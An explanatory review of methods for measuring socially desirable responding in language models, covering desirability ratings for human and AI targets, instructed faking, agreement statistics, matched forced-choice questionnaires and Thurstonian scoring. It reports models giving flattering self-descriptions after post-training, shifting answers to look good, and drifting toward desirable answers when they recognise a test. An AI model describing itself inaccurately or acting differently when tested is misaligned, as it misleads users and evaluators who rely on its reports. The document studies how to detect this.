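There is some indirect evidence that models agree more about people than about themselves. In their study of 45 questionnaires, Plisiecki and colleagues also used a third prompt, which asked models to answer as themselves and to treat questions about human experiences as questions about whatever serves a similar function in them. Compared with the neutral prompt, the prompt about a typical human made the models' answers much more alike, while this one raised the variance between models on a typical item by 20 per cent.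 This isn't a measure of desirability, and the models may differ because each was describing a different system. Still, it gives little reason to expect models to agree about an AI respondent as near-perfectly as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about an adult person.

If a model has no clear standard for judging an AI, it might give the rating it would give for a person, choose the midpoint or repeat its developer's policy. Any of these could produce stable ratings. Researchers can check whether a model is reusing its ratings for people by having it rate the same items for both targets. "Get chores done right away" scored 8.07 for an adult person. If it also scored about 8 for an AI assistant, the model would probably be ignoring the target or reading "chores" as any routine task. A lower score would show that the target affects the model's rating, but human ratings would be needed to check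 whether people agree with the new value.

### When the rater is also the subject

Unlike a human rater, a language model that rates items for an AI is judging its own kind, and its developer has trained it in how to talk about itself. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) compared how 67 models described themselves before and after post-training, the stage at which a developer turns a text predictor into an assistant. Agreement with statements about warmth, absorption and meaning rose in 62 of the 67, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

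Responses to statements about distress, loss of control and personal flaws followed a different pattern. The average change was small, but some models came to reject such statements about themselves while still accepting them for a person. In one group of 41 models, the quarter that agreed least with these statements scored .19 on the distress items when answering as themselves and .47 when simulating a human. The quarter that agreed most scored .54 as themselves and .58 as a human. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B fell from .47 to .08 on the whole set of statements after post-training. The researchers compare this to socially desirable responding by proxy, in which the people who prepare the training data manage the impression the model gives.

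These are self-descriptions, and nobody has shown that ratings for an AI follow the same pattern. But a model that has learned to deny losing control of its emotions probably wouldn't rate "My emotions get out of control" as harmless in an AI. A low rating might reflect what people think, the developer's policy, or a habit of denial triggered by the word "AI".

Whether this matters depends on the purpose. If a researcher wants to know how an assistant's self-description looks to the public, the model's training is a source of bias. If the aim is to detect whether a model describes itself favorably by its own standards, a rater with the same training may be the right choice. Contreras found that self-descriptions on one factor matched the ratings of model judges better than those of human raters, which fits the idea that models share such standards. A researcher could try to separate the two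 by comparing ratings from the same model before and after post-training, though models are noisier before it. On the scale that includes distress, internal consistency was .62 before post-training and .87 after.

*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (Yazan, 2026) is the closest to a study with a changed target. Yazan took 32 qualities, such as honesty, pride and clarity about one's preferences, from five questionnaires about how people see themselves. For each of the 496 possible pairs, in both orders, four models had to choose which quality a future update should improve. In half of the versions the update was to "you", and in the other half it was to "an AI assistant".

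When the update went to the model itself, honesty won 84.3 per cent of its comparisons on average and pride won 9.7 per cent. The ranking stayed mostly the same when the update went to another AI assistant, but 16 of the 128 win rates (32 qualities in each of four models) changed significantly. Claude Sonnet 5 chose pride in 17.7 per cent of comparisons for itself and 37.1 per cent for the other assistant. Gemma 4, a Google model, chose satisfaction with what it is in 8.1 per cent for itself and 41.9 per cent for the other assistant. GPT-5.6 Terra, from OpenAI, chose the ability to explain what it is really like 25.8 percentage points less often for the other assistant than for itself.

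Researchers who use models as raters should choose deliberately between "you" and "an AI assistant" as the target, because the two are not interchangeable. The percentages are not desirability values, since a quality may lose because the model already treats it as sufficient, and all 32 qualities were worded positively. Nearly half of the clear choices by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.8 flipped when the two options changed places. Yazan counted these pairs as ties, which keeps position from favouring either quality but makes the differences between qualities less certain. The study did not give people the same choices, and both targets were AIs, so it can't show how values for an AI differ from values for a person.

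### Asking the model to make a good impression

A researcher can also find out what a model treats as desirable without asking for ratings. In *instructed faking*, the researcher tells the respondent to answer a questionnaire in a way that makes the best impression, and usually to answer it again honestly. The average answer to each item under the first instruction can serve as its behavioural desirability value. If a model told to look good always rates "I pay attention to details" as very accurate, it evidently treats agreement with that item as desirable.

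Okada and colleagues used such an instruction, taken from earlier research on people, which told respondents to answer "in order to give a really good impression" and to appear "in the best possible light". But each request first described a human character and told the model to answer as that person would, so the results show which answers models give to make a person look good. No published study appears to have given the instruction to a model answering as an AI. Researchers could easily change the request to say that the respondent is a general-purpose AI assistant and should answer so as to make the best impression on the adults who might use it.

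The two methods can disagree, as these invented figures for an AI assistant show:

| Item | Rated desirability of being like this (1–9) | Answer under the honest instruction (1–7) | Answer under the good-impression instruction (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I pay attention to details" | 8.3 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| "I take charge" | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| "I sometimes make mistakes" | 2.3 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| "I seldom feel blue" | 5.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

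The answers about details rise by only 0.2 points because the honest answer is already near the top of the scale, so the good-impression answer is a better measure of desirability than the change from the honest answer. The two methods give opposite results for the item about mistakes because the ratings in the table measure how desirable it is to have the trait, while good-impression answers depend on how a claim looks. Good-impression answers are therefore better compared with ratings of claims.

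Good-impression answers have an advantage over a single rating of the item when the most extreme answer isn't the best one. A respondent who thinks that "moderately accurate" looks better than "very accurate" can choose it, as people did in the second study by Kuncel and Tellegen. The answer of 4.0 to "I seldom feel blue" is harder to interpret. The model may treat the middle answer as the best, treat all the answers as equally good, or avoid any claim about moods. Having it rate each possible answer separately would help distinguish these explanations.

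Training for honesty also complicates the method. A model may decide that truthful answers make the best impression, or refuse to give any other kind. It would then answer the same way under both instructions, but so would a model whose "honest" answers were already flattering. The audience also matters. "I take charge" might impress someone looking for an agent to run a project but worry someone testing whether the model stays under human control.

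Ratings are the better choice for a general table of values, because a researcher can put the same question to people and to models and can separate having a trait from claiming it. A matched questionnaire has to withstand a particular model trying to look good, and good-impression answers are closer to that situation. Seitz and colleagues found that ratings predicted quite well how people posing as job applicants changed their answers. Nobody seems to have tested whether this holds for models answering as an AI, although the data would be quick to collect, since Okada and colleagues collected all their desirability ratings in two days.

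A researcher who builds a questionnaire from good-impression answers should test it on other models and with a different instruction. Testing it on the same model with the same instruction would make it look harder to fake than it is, because the researcher chose the items to fit that model's answers.

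## Measuring whether two sets of ratings agree

Researchers could get desirability values for an AI from people's ratings, models' ratings or the answers models give when trying to make a good impression, and these three sources may disagree. Researchers usually check this by correlating two sets of values across items. This is a poor test for a desirability-matched questionnaire, as Diers's mismatched pairs suggested.

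### The four sets

A full comparison needs people and models to rate the same items, on the same scale, for an adult person and for an AI assistant. Half of these ratings exist in some form:

| Raters | For an adult person | For an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 adjectives, and older values for statements such as those in the MMPI | Nothing published |
| Models | 100 statements and 100 adjectives | Nothing published |

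The adjective norms come from *An English list of trait words* (Britz, Rader and colleagues, 2022), and the models' values come from *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. The two sources share only the 100 adjectives. Plisiecki and colleagues had three students rate 300 questionnaire items, but for an unspecified "respondent".

For an AI target, only substitutes are available. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports, for example, that 18 per cent of respondents rejected an AI that influences users' opinions, but a count of rejections can't be converted to a rating from 1 to 9. The choices that Yazan collected from models don't provide such ratings either. Changing who received the update shifted those choices more often (16 significant shifts) than making the improvement costly (seven) or letting the developers choose (three).

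Each comparison between the four sets answers a different question:

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| People's values for a person and for an AI | Does the target matter to people? |
| People's and models' values for a person | Does the kind of rater matter for the familiar target? |
| People's and models' values for an AI | Can models replace people as raters for an AI? |
| Models' values for a person and for an AI | Does the target matter to models? |
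| People's shift and models' shift on each item | Do models change their ratings as people do? |

An item's shift is its desirability rating for an AI minus its rating for a person. If human raters lower "I take charge" from 6.8 for a person to 3.2 for an AI, and models lower it from 7.0 to 5.5 (all invented numbers), the models' shift is in the right direction but less than half as large as the human raters' shift.

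People's and models' values for an AI can correlate highly even when a model's ratings don't change with the target, so the shifts need to be compared too. Suppose that people's ratings for a person match the models' exactly on the 60 statements in the published matched questionnaire, and that people give the same ratings for an AI except on ten typical desirable statements, which they rate 3 points lower. A model that repeated its ratings for a person would still correlate at about .93 with people's ratings for an AI. Its shifts would all be zero, but only the comparison of shifts would show this.

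### Six items, two groups of people

The next table compares invented ratings for an AI assistant from models and two groups of people. The statements are three pairs from the published questionnaire.

| Pair | Statement | Models | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I pay attention to details" | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | "I enjoy thinking about things" | 8.0 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| 2 | "I keep in the background" | 5.0 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
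| 2 | "I do not like poetry" | 5.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 3 | "I worry about things" | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 3 | "I have difficulty understanding abstract ideas" | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely two sets of values follow a straight line. With *x* for the models' values and *y* for the people's, and bars for averages, it is

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²].

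For Group A this gives 32.4 / √(36 × 32.14) = .95. The *mean difference* is the people's average minus the models', or 4.5 − 5.0 = −0.5.

The *intraclass correlation for absolute agreement* also counts a difference in overall level between the two sets of ratings as disagreement. It is the ratio of the variance between items to the total variance. The same ratio measured consistency across a model's repeated runs, but here the two sets of ratings replace the runs.

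In an analysis of variance for Group A, the variance between items is 6.48, the variance between the two sets' overall levels is 0.07 and the remaining variance is 0.33. The ICC is therefore 6.48 / 6.88 = .94.

The *pair gap* is the difference between the two values in a pair. All three gaps are zero in the models' values, so a researcher who relied on those values would call the pairs matched. The gaps are 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2 in Group A's values.

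| Compared with the models | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | .95 | .87 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | .94 | .83 |
| Mean difference | −0.50 | −0.67 |
| Average pair gap in the people's values | 1.4 | 0 |

Group A agrees better with the models on the first three measures, even though every pair is clearly mismatched for Group A and perfectly matched for Group B. Correlation would therefore lead someone to choose the wrong group.

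Absolute agreement can mislead in the other direction. If the models had rated every statement one point higher, the ICC for Group A would fall from .94 to .82, but the pair gaps would not change, because the extra point cancels when one value is subtracted from another. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend reporting the ICC for absolute agreement alongside the ICC for consistency, which excludes the variance between the sets' overall levels. When the consistency ICC is clearly higher, one set's ratings are systematically higher than the other's. Here the consistency ICC is .95 with or without the extra point, so the drop to .82 comes entirely from the difference in level.

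Whether a researcher needs consistency or absolute agreement depends on how they will use the values. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* points out that consistency is enough for picking the highest and lowest faces, but picking faces above a fixed score requires absolute agreement. Selecting statements rated between 4.5 and 5.5 also requires absolute agreement. Matching pairs requires correct differences between items of similar value, which none of the overall measures tests directly.

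Bland and Altman, in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, call correlation misleading for deciding whether a new measurement technique can replace an old one. Replacing human raters with models is one such case.

### From a correlation to a pair of items

The evidence that models can supply human desirability values is a correlation of .95 with the adjective norms. To see what this implies for a pair, suppose that a researcher predicts people's values from the models' values with the best-fitting straight line. The errors of prediction have a standard deviation of

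*σ*√(1 − *r*²),

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the people's values. The models' values for the 60 statements in the matched questionnaire have a standard deviation of just under 3 points. If people's values spread equally widely and the correlation is .95, the leftover error is

3 × √(1 − .95²) = 3 × 0.312 = 0.94 points per item.

If the errors for the two items in a pair are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 0.94 points, the error in the difference between the items has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.94, or about 1.3 points. Okada and colleagues matched their pairs to within 0.18 points, with an average gap of 0.03, which is much finer than the accuracy of the values supports. If the errors are normally distributed, the items in only about 11 per cent of perfectly matched pairs would be within 0.18 points of each other in the desirability values people give, and in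 45 per cent they would be more than a point apart.

The .95 is an estimate from 100 adjectives. For GPT-5, its 95 per cent interval is .927 to .966, which corresponds to pair errors of 1.6 to 1.1 points.

There are bigger reasons to treat the 1.3 as rough. The correlation is for single adjectives, and models may do better or worse with statements. People also rated the adjectives from −3 to +3 while the models used 1 to 9, so the check shows only that the two sets follow a line, not whether the models' ratings are higher or lower overall or too widely spread. If people's values for the statements are less spread out than the models', as they were for the German words that GPT-4o rated, the error in points is smaller.

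The factor of √2 also assumes that the two errors in a pair are unrelated. If models overrated both items by the same amount, the errors would cancel. This is less likely when the two items measure different traits, as they do in every published pair. A model that generally overrated conscientiousness, for example, would overrate only the conscientiousness item in a pair.

### Why obviously good and bad items inflate a correlation

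The 60 statements fall into two clusters. The models rated 32 above 6.4, 24 below 3.3, and only four in between. Within each cluster the standard deviation is about 0.7 points, compared with nearly 3 for the whole list. Almost all the variation is between statements like "I respect others" and statements like "I cut others to pieces", which any competent rater can tell apart.

A simple exercise shows how much this inflates the correlation. Take the 60 published values and shuffle them at random among the 32 good statements, among the 24 bad ones and among the four in the middle. The shuffled values know nothing about which good statement is better than another, but on average they correlate with the original ones at

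1 − (variance within the three groups / total variance) = 1 − 0.48/8.66 = .945.

On this list, then, a correlation of .95 would be almost no evidence that two sets of raters agree about similar items, and a researcher would pair only similar items.

The adjectives are a harder test because they vary more within the good and bad groups. From the averages and standard deviations that Britz and colleagues report for desirable and undesirable words, about 84 per cent of the variance lies between the two groups. Raters who agreed only on which words are good and which are bad would correlate at about .84. The observed .95 is higher, so the models did agree with people about finer differences. If the 100 sampled adjectives resemble the full list, and the models' values have a similar spread, the correlation within each group is

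(.95 − .84) / (1 − .84) = .69,

which is respectable but much less impressive than .95.

This suggests that the estimate of 1.3 points is too pessimistic. That estimate depends on the overall correlation staying at .95 when the list changes, which for these statements would mean practically no agreement within the clusters. It would also be reasonable to assume that the error in points is the same as for the adjectives, about 0.7, or that the models rank similar statements as well as they rank similar adjectives, with a correlation of .69. The second assumption would raise the overall correlation for the statements to about .98.

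| What carries over from adjectives to statements | Error per item | Error per pair |
|---|---|---|
| The overall correlation of .95 | 0.94 | 1.3 |
| The error in points | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| The correlation of .69 within the good and bad groups | 0.56 | 0.8 |

The smallest of these pair errors is more than four times the largest published gap. Only human ratings of the statements can show which assumption is closest.

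Agreement is therefore worth checking among items of similar value. One way is to sort the items into bands by the average of their two ratings and calculate the error in each band. The error should be in points, because a correlation within a narrow band will be low even when the raters differ very little. The bands also show whether the error changes along the scale. In the human norms, raters disagreed most about words near the middle, so the models' errors may be largest there too. The list's four statements near the middle are too few to test this well.

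A more direct check is to list every pair of items that one set rates as nearly equal, say within 0.2 points, and look up the gap between the same two items in the other set. With 100 items there are 4,950 possible pairs, so even a strict limit should leave plenty to examine.

### Correcting for noise in the human averages

Some of the disagreement between models and people comes from the human averages being based on a limited number of raters. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two sets' reliabilities:

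*r*_corrected = *r* / √(reliability of set 1 × reliability of set 2).

The result estimates how well the two sets would correlate if each were an average over unlimited ratings. The models' averages hardly need correcting, because their reliability across repeated runs is close to 1. The size of the correction for the people's averages depends heavily on how many people gave ratings.

Three students rated items for Plisiecki and colleagues, and the reliability of their averaged ratings was between .87 and .93 for desirability and the four other properties on which they were reasonably consistent. A model whose ratings matched the true values exactly would correlate with these averages at only .93 to .96, the square roots of the reliabilities, so a correlation of .95 could be as high as perfect ratings would score.

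The adjective norms are much less noisy because about 200 people rated each word. Ratings of "eccentric" have a standard deviation of 1.29 on the seven-point scale, so the standard error of their average is about 0.09, or 0.12 on a nine-point scale. Removing an error of that size from the 0.70 points per adjective leaves 0.69. The correlation of .99 between men's and women's averages implies a reliability of .995 for the full sample, and correcting for that reliability raises the .95 to only .952.

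The published split-half correlations of .96 and .94 allow for more noise in the ratings. They imply a reliability of about .97 and a corrected correlation of .962. This would reduce the error per statement from 0.94 to 0.81 points and the pair error from 1.3 to 1.15, so noise may explain some of the shortfall, but not most of it.

The correction accounts only for the noise that the reliability measures. Differences between samples or instructions remain, and these can be as large as the differences between models and people. The norms of Britz and colleagues correlated no better with the older human ratings (.95) than with the models' ratings, perhaps because the older raters had judged how desirable each characteristic was for oneself. This evidence therefore doesn't show that the models are poor raters. Agreement between two human sets also doesn't guarantee well-matched pairs, since pairs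 built from one set could be about as badly mismatched in the other as pairs built from the models' ratings.

### A study that would settle it

A study of all four sets would be no larger than the one behind the adjective norms.

The test could use 120 statements, starting with the 60 in the published questionnaire. Another 30 should come from the middle of the desirability scale, where that questionnaire has almost none. The last 30 should be statements whose desirability probably changes when the respondent is an AI, such as "I take charge" and "I sometimes make mistakes". Without these, a model could pass without taking into account that the respondent is an AI.

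The number of human raters needed depends on how small a pair gap the study has to detect. With *n* raters per item and ratings with a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of a pair gap from noise alone is *s*√(2/*n*), if the errors in the two averages are independent. Reducing it to 0.18 points requires 89 raters per item when *s* is 1.2 and 356 when *s* is 2.4, which is plausible for an AI target that divides people. If 360 people rated all 120 statements for an adult person and another 360 rated them for an AI assistant, the study would need 720 people. Britz and colleagues had 822, who each rated 250 words on two properties in a median of 36.5 minutes.

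The study should randomly assign each person to one of the two targets. Both groups should rate how good the claim looks, not how desirable the trait is, on the scale from 1 to 9. The models should get the same instructions, with a separate request for each target. The existing model values can't replace these new ratings because they are for having the trait rather than claiming it. The study should include models from several developers and test each model with a few rewordings of the instructions.

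The analysis would start with how much people's ratings shift between the two targets. If these shifts are hardly larger than noise, the target has little effect and human norms for a person are good enough. With 120 statements, about six would appear to shift by chance at the usual 5 per cent level, so the tests need a correction for multiple comparisons, like the one Yazan used for 32 qualities. The models' shifts would then be plotted against people's. A slope near 1 would mean that the models' ratings shift as far as people's do, and a slope near 0 would mean that the target barely affects them.

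To test the pairs, the researcher would use the models' AI values to find pairs of statements that differ by less than 0.2 points, then measure the gaps between the same statements in the people's AI values, after subtracting the noise variance. As a benchmark, a second sample of people, recruited elsewhere, could supply its own matched pairs for the same test. If the gaps are about as small for the models' pairs as for the second sample's, models are good enough to replace human raters for matching, whatever the overall correlation. If the gaps are clearly larger for the models' pairs, the models' ratings can still help to sort good statements from bad ones, but people will have to supply the values for the final pairs.

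## Building and scoring a desirability-matched questionnaire

On a desirability-matched questionnaire, the respondent compares statements such as "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily". *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* gives both a desirability value of 8.07, so a respondent that wants to make a good impression gains nothing by preferring one. It also can't fully endorse both, as it could on a Likert scale.

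The two statements also measure different traits, conscientiousness and extraversion. If neither choice makes the respondent look better, the choice should depend on which trait the respondent has more of. Two equally desirable statements about the same trait would be just as hard to fake, but the choice between them would reveal little about how much of it the respondent has. An unmatched pair is easy to fake, since almost anyone who wanted to look good would choose "Make friends easily" over "Don't see things through" (1.52).

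Forced choice reduces faking in people but doesn't prevent it. In *The Fakeability of Personality Measurement with Graded Paired Comparisons*, Schulte, Kaup and colleagues (2024) cite a meta-analysis in which people who tried to look good raised their scores by 0.75 standard deviations on Likert questionnaires and by 0.41 on forced-choice ones. Many forced-choice questionnaires aren't matched on desirability, which may explain part of the 0.41. In Schulte and colleagues' own experiment, the shift in people's answers to a pair correlated almost perfectly with the difference in desirability between its two statements.

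### Choosing 30 pairs

Okada and colleagues started from the 100 Big Five statements that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated. They dropped two statements about voting, because how people vote depends on their country's institutions and voter eligibility as well as personality. The remaining 98 statements can form about 3,800 pairs that combine different traits. The researchers needed 30 of these pairs, with no statement used twice.

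Let *s*ⱼ be the desirability value of statement *j*, and let *x*ⱼₖ be 1 if the questionnaire pairs statements *j* and *k* and 0 if it doesn't. An optimisation program first finds the smallest *m* for which

|*s*ⱼ − *s*ₖ| *x*ⱼₖ ≤ *m* for every possible pair,

so *m* is the largest gap in the questionnaire. It then keeps *m* at that minimum and minimises the sum of the squared gaps,

Σ (*s*ⱼ − *s*ₖ)² *x*ⱼₖ.

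The order of the two steps matters. Three pairs with gaps of 0.3, 0 and 0 have a smaller sum of squares (0.09) than three pairs with gaps of 0.2 (0.12), but the 0.3 gap gives a respondent the best opportunity to look good. The first step rules out that pair. The second step then selects gaps of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 over three gaps of 0.2, although the largest gap is the same.

Without constraints, the program might choose mostly the traits whose statements are easiest to match. The researchers therefore required each trait to appear in exactly 12 pairs, and each of the ten possible combinations of two traits to appear in exactly three. They also required at least 30 per cent of each trait's statements to be positively keyed, meaning that agreement indicates more of the trait, and at least 30 per cent to be negatively keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less. Between 12 and 18 of the 30 pairs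 had to combine a positively keyed statement with a negatively keyed one.

These are five of the resulting pairs:

| First statement | Indicates | Value | Second statement | Indicates | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect others | Agreeableness | 9.00 | Remain calm under pressure | Low neuroticism | 9.00 |
| Get chores done right away | Conscientiousness | 8.07 | Make friends easily | Extraversion | 8.07 |
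| Believe that others have good intentions | Agreeableness | 7.43 | Can say things beautifully | Openness | 7.62 |
| Am the life of the party | Extraversion | 6.47 | Enjoy wild flights of fantasy | Openness | 6.45 |
| Don't put my mind on the task at hand | Low conscientiousness | 1.65 | Often feel blue | Neuroticism | 1.63 |

The pair about good intentions and saying things beautifully has the largest gap, 0.18 points before rounding. The average gap is 0.03, and nine pairs have no gap. The pairs are very closely matched by the usual standards. *A Comparison of Optimization Algorithms for Forced-Choice Questionnaire Assembly* (Escudero, Sorrel and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.50 points on a five-point scale as a common limit, equivalent to a full point on a scale from 1 to 9.

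The program used only desirability, traits and keying. It had no data on how strongly each statement reflects its trait, which affects the precision of the scores. Escudero and colleagues compared several ways of assembling pairs in simulations, and the most reliable scores came from an algorithm that maximised reliability directly while keeping pairs within the desirability limit.

### Why counting choices isn't enough

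The simplest way to score the answers would be to give a trait one point whenever the respondent prefers its statement. With 30 pairs of positively keyed statements, every respondent would have 30 points in total, so one with nine points for conscientiousness would have 21 left for the other four traits. Psychologists call such scores *ipsative*. Letting the respondent rate how strongly it prefers a statement doesn't change this if the two statements in each pair share a fixed number of points.

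Ipsative scores rank traits within one respondent but are a poor basis for comparing respondents. Suppose one person is two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness and one above in extraversion, while another is average in conscientiousness and one below in extraversion. Both prefer the statement about chores to the one about friends, so both get the same point, even though the first person is two standard deviations higher in both traits.

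The fixed total also produces correlations between scores that don't reflect the traits themselves. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, show that if *k* ipsative scales have equal variances, their average correlation must be −1/(*k* − 1). For five traits that is −.25, whatever the true correlations are. The scales' covariances with any outside measure must also sum to zero, so if conscientiousness scores rise with job performance, scores on at least one other trait must fall as performance rises.

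### Choices as differences between utilities

A better method starts from a model of how a respondent chooses. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, who later worked with Edwards on scaling, proposed that each option has a *utility* for the person choosing and that the person picks the option with the higher utility. For a questionnaire statement, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares interpret the utility as how much the statement seems to the respondent to be like them. Nobody observes the utilities directly, only which one was higher. The *Thurstonian item response model*, which Brown and Maydeu-Olivares introduced in *Item response modeling of forced-choice questionnaires*, connects them to traits. The utility of statement *i* is

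*t*ᵢ = *μ*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ*θ* + *ε*ᵢ,

where *μ*ᵢ is the statement's average utility across respondents, *θ* is the respondent's level on the trait it measures, *a*ᵢ is how strongly its utility depends on that trait, and *ε*ᵢ covers everything else that affects how well it fits. The respondent prefers statement *i* to statement *k* if *t*ᵢ − *t*ₖ is above zero.

Okada and colleagues used a version for graded answers. Their scale runs from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) through 4 (about the same) to 7 (the right statement is much more accurate). The model first calculates

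*η* = (*a*_R*θ*_R − *a*_L*θ*_L) / √2.

The letters R and L refer to the right and left statements, so *θ*_R is the respondent's level on the trait that the right statement measures. The weight *a* is negative for negatively keyed statements. Dividing by √2 keeps the difference on about the same scale as a single utility. The probability of an answer *Y* of at least *k* is then

P(*Y* ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*κ*ₖ₋₁ − *η*)), for *k* from 2 to 7.

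The six thresholds, *κ*₁ to *κ*₆, separate the seven answers. Each pair of statements has its own thresholds, which also account for any general preference for one statement over the other, as *μ* does in the simpler version.

In an example with invented values, the statement about chores is on the left with a weight of 1.2, and the one about friends is on the right with a weight of 1.0. The respondent is 1.5 standard deviations above average on conscientiousness and 0.5 below average on extraversion. Multiplying each weight by the respondent's trait level gives 1.8 and −0.5, so *η* is (−0.5 − 1.8)/√2 = −1.63. If the thresholds are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the probability of an answer of 4 or more is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5 + 1.63)) = .24. The respondent therefore has a 76 per cent chance of favouring the statement about chores.

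In practice, a statistical program works backwards from the answers to estimate the weights, thresholds and trait levels that best account for them, assuming that each trait has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because each trait is paired with different traits and the weights vary, the scores no longer have to add up to a fixed total. For the Likert version, the researchers replaced *η* with *aθ* for the single statement and kept the rest of the formula, so scores from both formats are on comparable scales.

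### The overall level of a profile

Suppose the respondent in the example tries to look good and answers as if both traits were one standard deviation higher. The products become 3.0 and 0.5, *η* becomes −1.77, and the chance of favouring the statement about chores rises only from 76 to 78 per cent. With equal weights, the chance wouldn't change. Matching therefore limits the effect of trying to look good, but it also means that someone who really is more conscientious and more outgoing gives nearly the same answers as someone who isn't.

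Schulte, Holling and Bürkner used simulations to examine this problem in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* (2020). When both statements in every pair are keyed the same way, the answers give good information about differences between traits but little about their overall level. Thurstonian scores from such questionnaires remained partly ipsative even with 30 traits.

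Pairs with mixed keying would help, because a respondent who is high on both traits accepts the positively keyed statement and rejects the negatively keyed one. But when more of each trait is desirable, such a pair combines a desirable statement with an undesirable one, and the better-looking choice is obvious. According to Escudero and colleagues, many test designers recommend making 15 to 40 per cent of pairs mixed and accepting slightly worse matching, while others argue that mixed pairs are unnecessary if the statements in each pair have sufficiently different weights.

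In the questionnaire by Okada and colleagues, 12 of the 30 pairs have mixed keying and are still closely matched, but all 12 involve neuroticism, the only one of the five traits on which a low level is desirable. For example, "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" count as a mixed pair only because staying calm indicates low neuroticism. Renaming the trait emotional stability and scoring it the other way gives every pair equal keying, so the questionnaire does not avoid the dilemma. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner warn that reversing a trait in this way only moves the problem elsewhere. The questionnaire can measure the average of agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, openness and emotional stability only through differences between the weights.

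That average matters a great deal for the profiles in the experiment. With neuroticism reversed, the human correlations from which the researchers generated them average .31, so the overall level accounts for

(1 + 4 × .31) / 5 = .45

of the total variance. A questionnaire that measured all the differences between traits perfectly but nothing about their overall level would correlate with the true trait levels at about √(1 − .45) = .74. Unequal weights could raise this somewhat, and random error would lower it.

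### Nine models under two instructions

To test whether the matched format reduces faking, Okada and colleagues created 50 personas, short descriptions of imaginary people. They drew each persona's five trait levels at random and turned them into sentences listing adjectives, with words such as "extremely" or "a bit" to show how strongly each applied.

Each model answered the 60 statements as each persona, twice in each format, once under the honest instruction and once under the good-impression instruction. The order of the statements or pairs was the same under both instructions. The nine models were three versions each of OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. The researchers collected the answers in December 2025, and all three companies have since replaced these models.

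For each model and trait, the effect of the instruction was

*d* = average shift across the 50 personas / standard deviation of the shifts,

with the sign reversed for neuroticism so that a positive value always means a more desirable profile. In the Likert format, all 45 shifts (nine models by five traits) were positive and statistically significant. In the matched format, only four of the 45 were significant. Every model's average shift was much smaller in the matched format, though some models still shifted noticeably.

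A shift that isn't significant may still be fairly large. With 50 personas and the study's correction for multiple tests, *d* had to reach roughly 0.5 to count as significant, and the researchers advise against using the scores when *d* is above 0.5. The study's *d* also differs slightly from the measure used in most research on people. Schulte and colleagues, for example, divide the average shift by the spread of the honest scores. The persona study divides it by the spread of the shifts, which makes a small change look large if it is nearly the same for every persona.

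The matched format was somewhat worse than the Likert format at recovering the assigned profiles. The researchers correlated the estimated trait levels with the assigned ones and treated .50 as acceptable and .70 as strong. Most of the matched results reached .50, but the Likert results were often higher. Part of the difference may come from the number of answers, because 60 statements give 60 Likert ratings but only 30 comparisons. Each trait is involved in 12 answers in both formats, but each comparison has to provide information about two traits. The difficulty of measuring the overall level probably contributes too. Doubling the number of pairs wouldn't remove that difficulty unless the new pairs had more varied weights or truly mixed keying.

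Okada and colleagues included the recovery check because a format could prevent faking by removing all differences between respondents. But the recovery results they compare with the shifts come from the honest instruction, and the differences might disappear only under the instruction to make a good impression. Suppose a model given that instruction treats both statements in every pair as perfect descriptions of itself and always answers "about the same". All 50 personas would get nearly the same flat profile. Since their honest scores average about zero on each trait, the average shift would also be about zero, and the format would seem to have worked even though the scores contained no information about the personas.

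Schulte and colleagues had 573 people complete either a Likert questionnaire or one made of graded pairs, first honestly and then as if applying for a job. Scores rose less with the graded pairs, but the correlation between people's honest and faked scores was no higher than with the Likert format. Graded pairs therefore did no better at keeping people in the right order. That order matters more than the average if the purpose is to compare several models. Researchers could calculate the same correlation for each of the nine models from answers that Okada and colleagues have already collected. It would show how much of the personas' profiles remained when the models tried to impress.

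Two of the nine models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also supplied the desirability ratings, so their figures are not a fully independent test. The other seven did not rate the items, so the overall result doesn't depend on this overlap.

### Models answering as people

Desirability values for an adult person suited the experiment because the models answered as human personas. The personas also gave the researchers known profiles to compare the scores with, which Edwards and most later researchers lacked.

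The experiment doesn't show what a model does when it answers as itself. Okada and colleagues suggest that their measure could also be used without a faking instruction, where a model drifts towards desirable answers because it recognises a test. They say this drift could hide the character assigned to an assistant, tutor or mental-health chatbot. Measuring the shift in a model answering as itself would be easy, because it requires only the two instructions. Checking the scores would be harder, since nobody has assigned the model a true profile. Researchers would need another standard, such as ratings of the model's behaviour like those Contreras collected. They would also need pairs matched for an AI.

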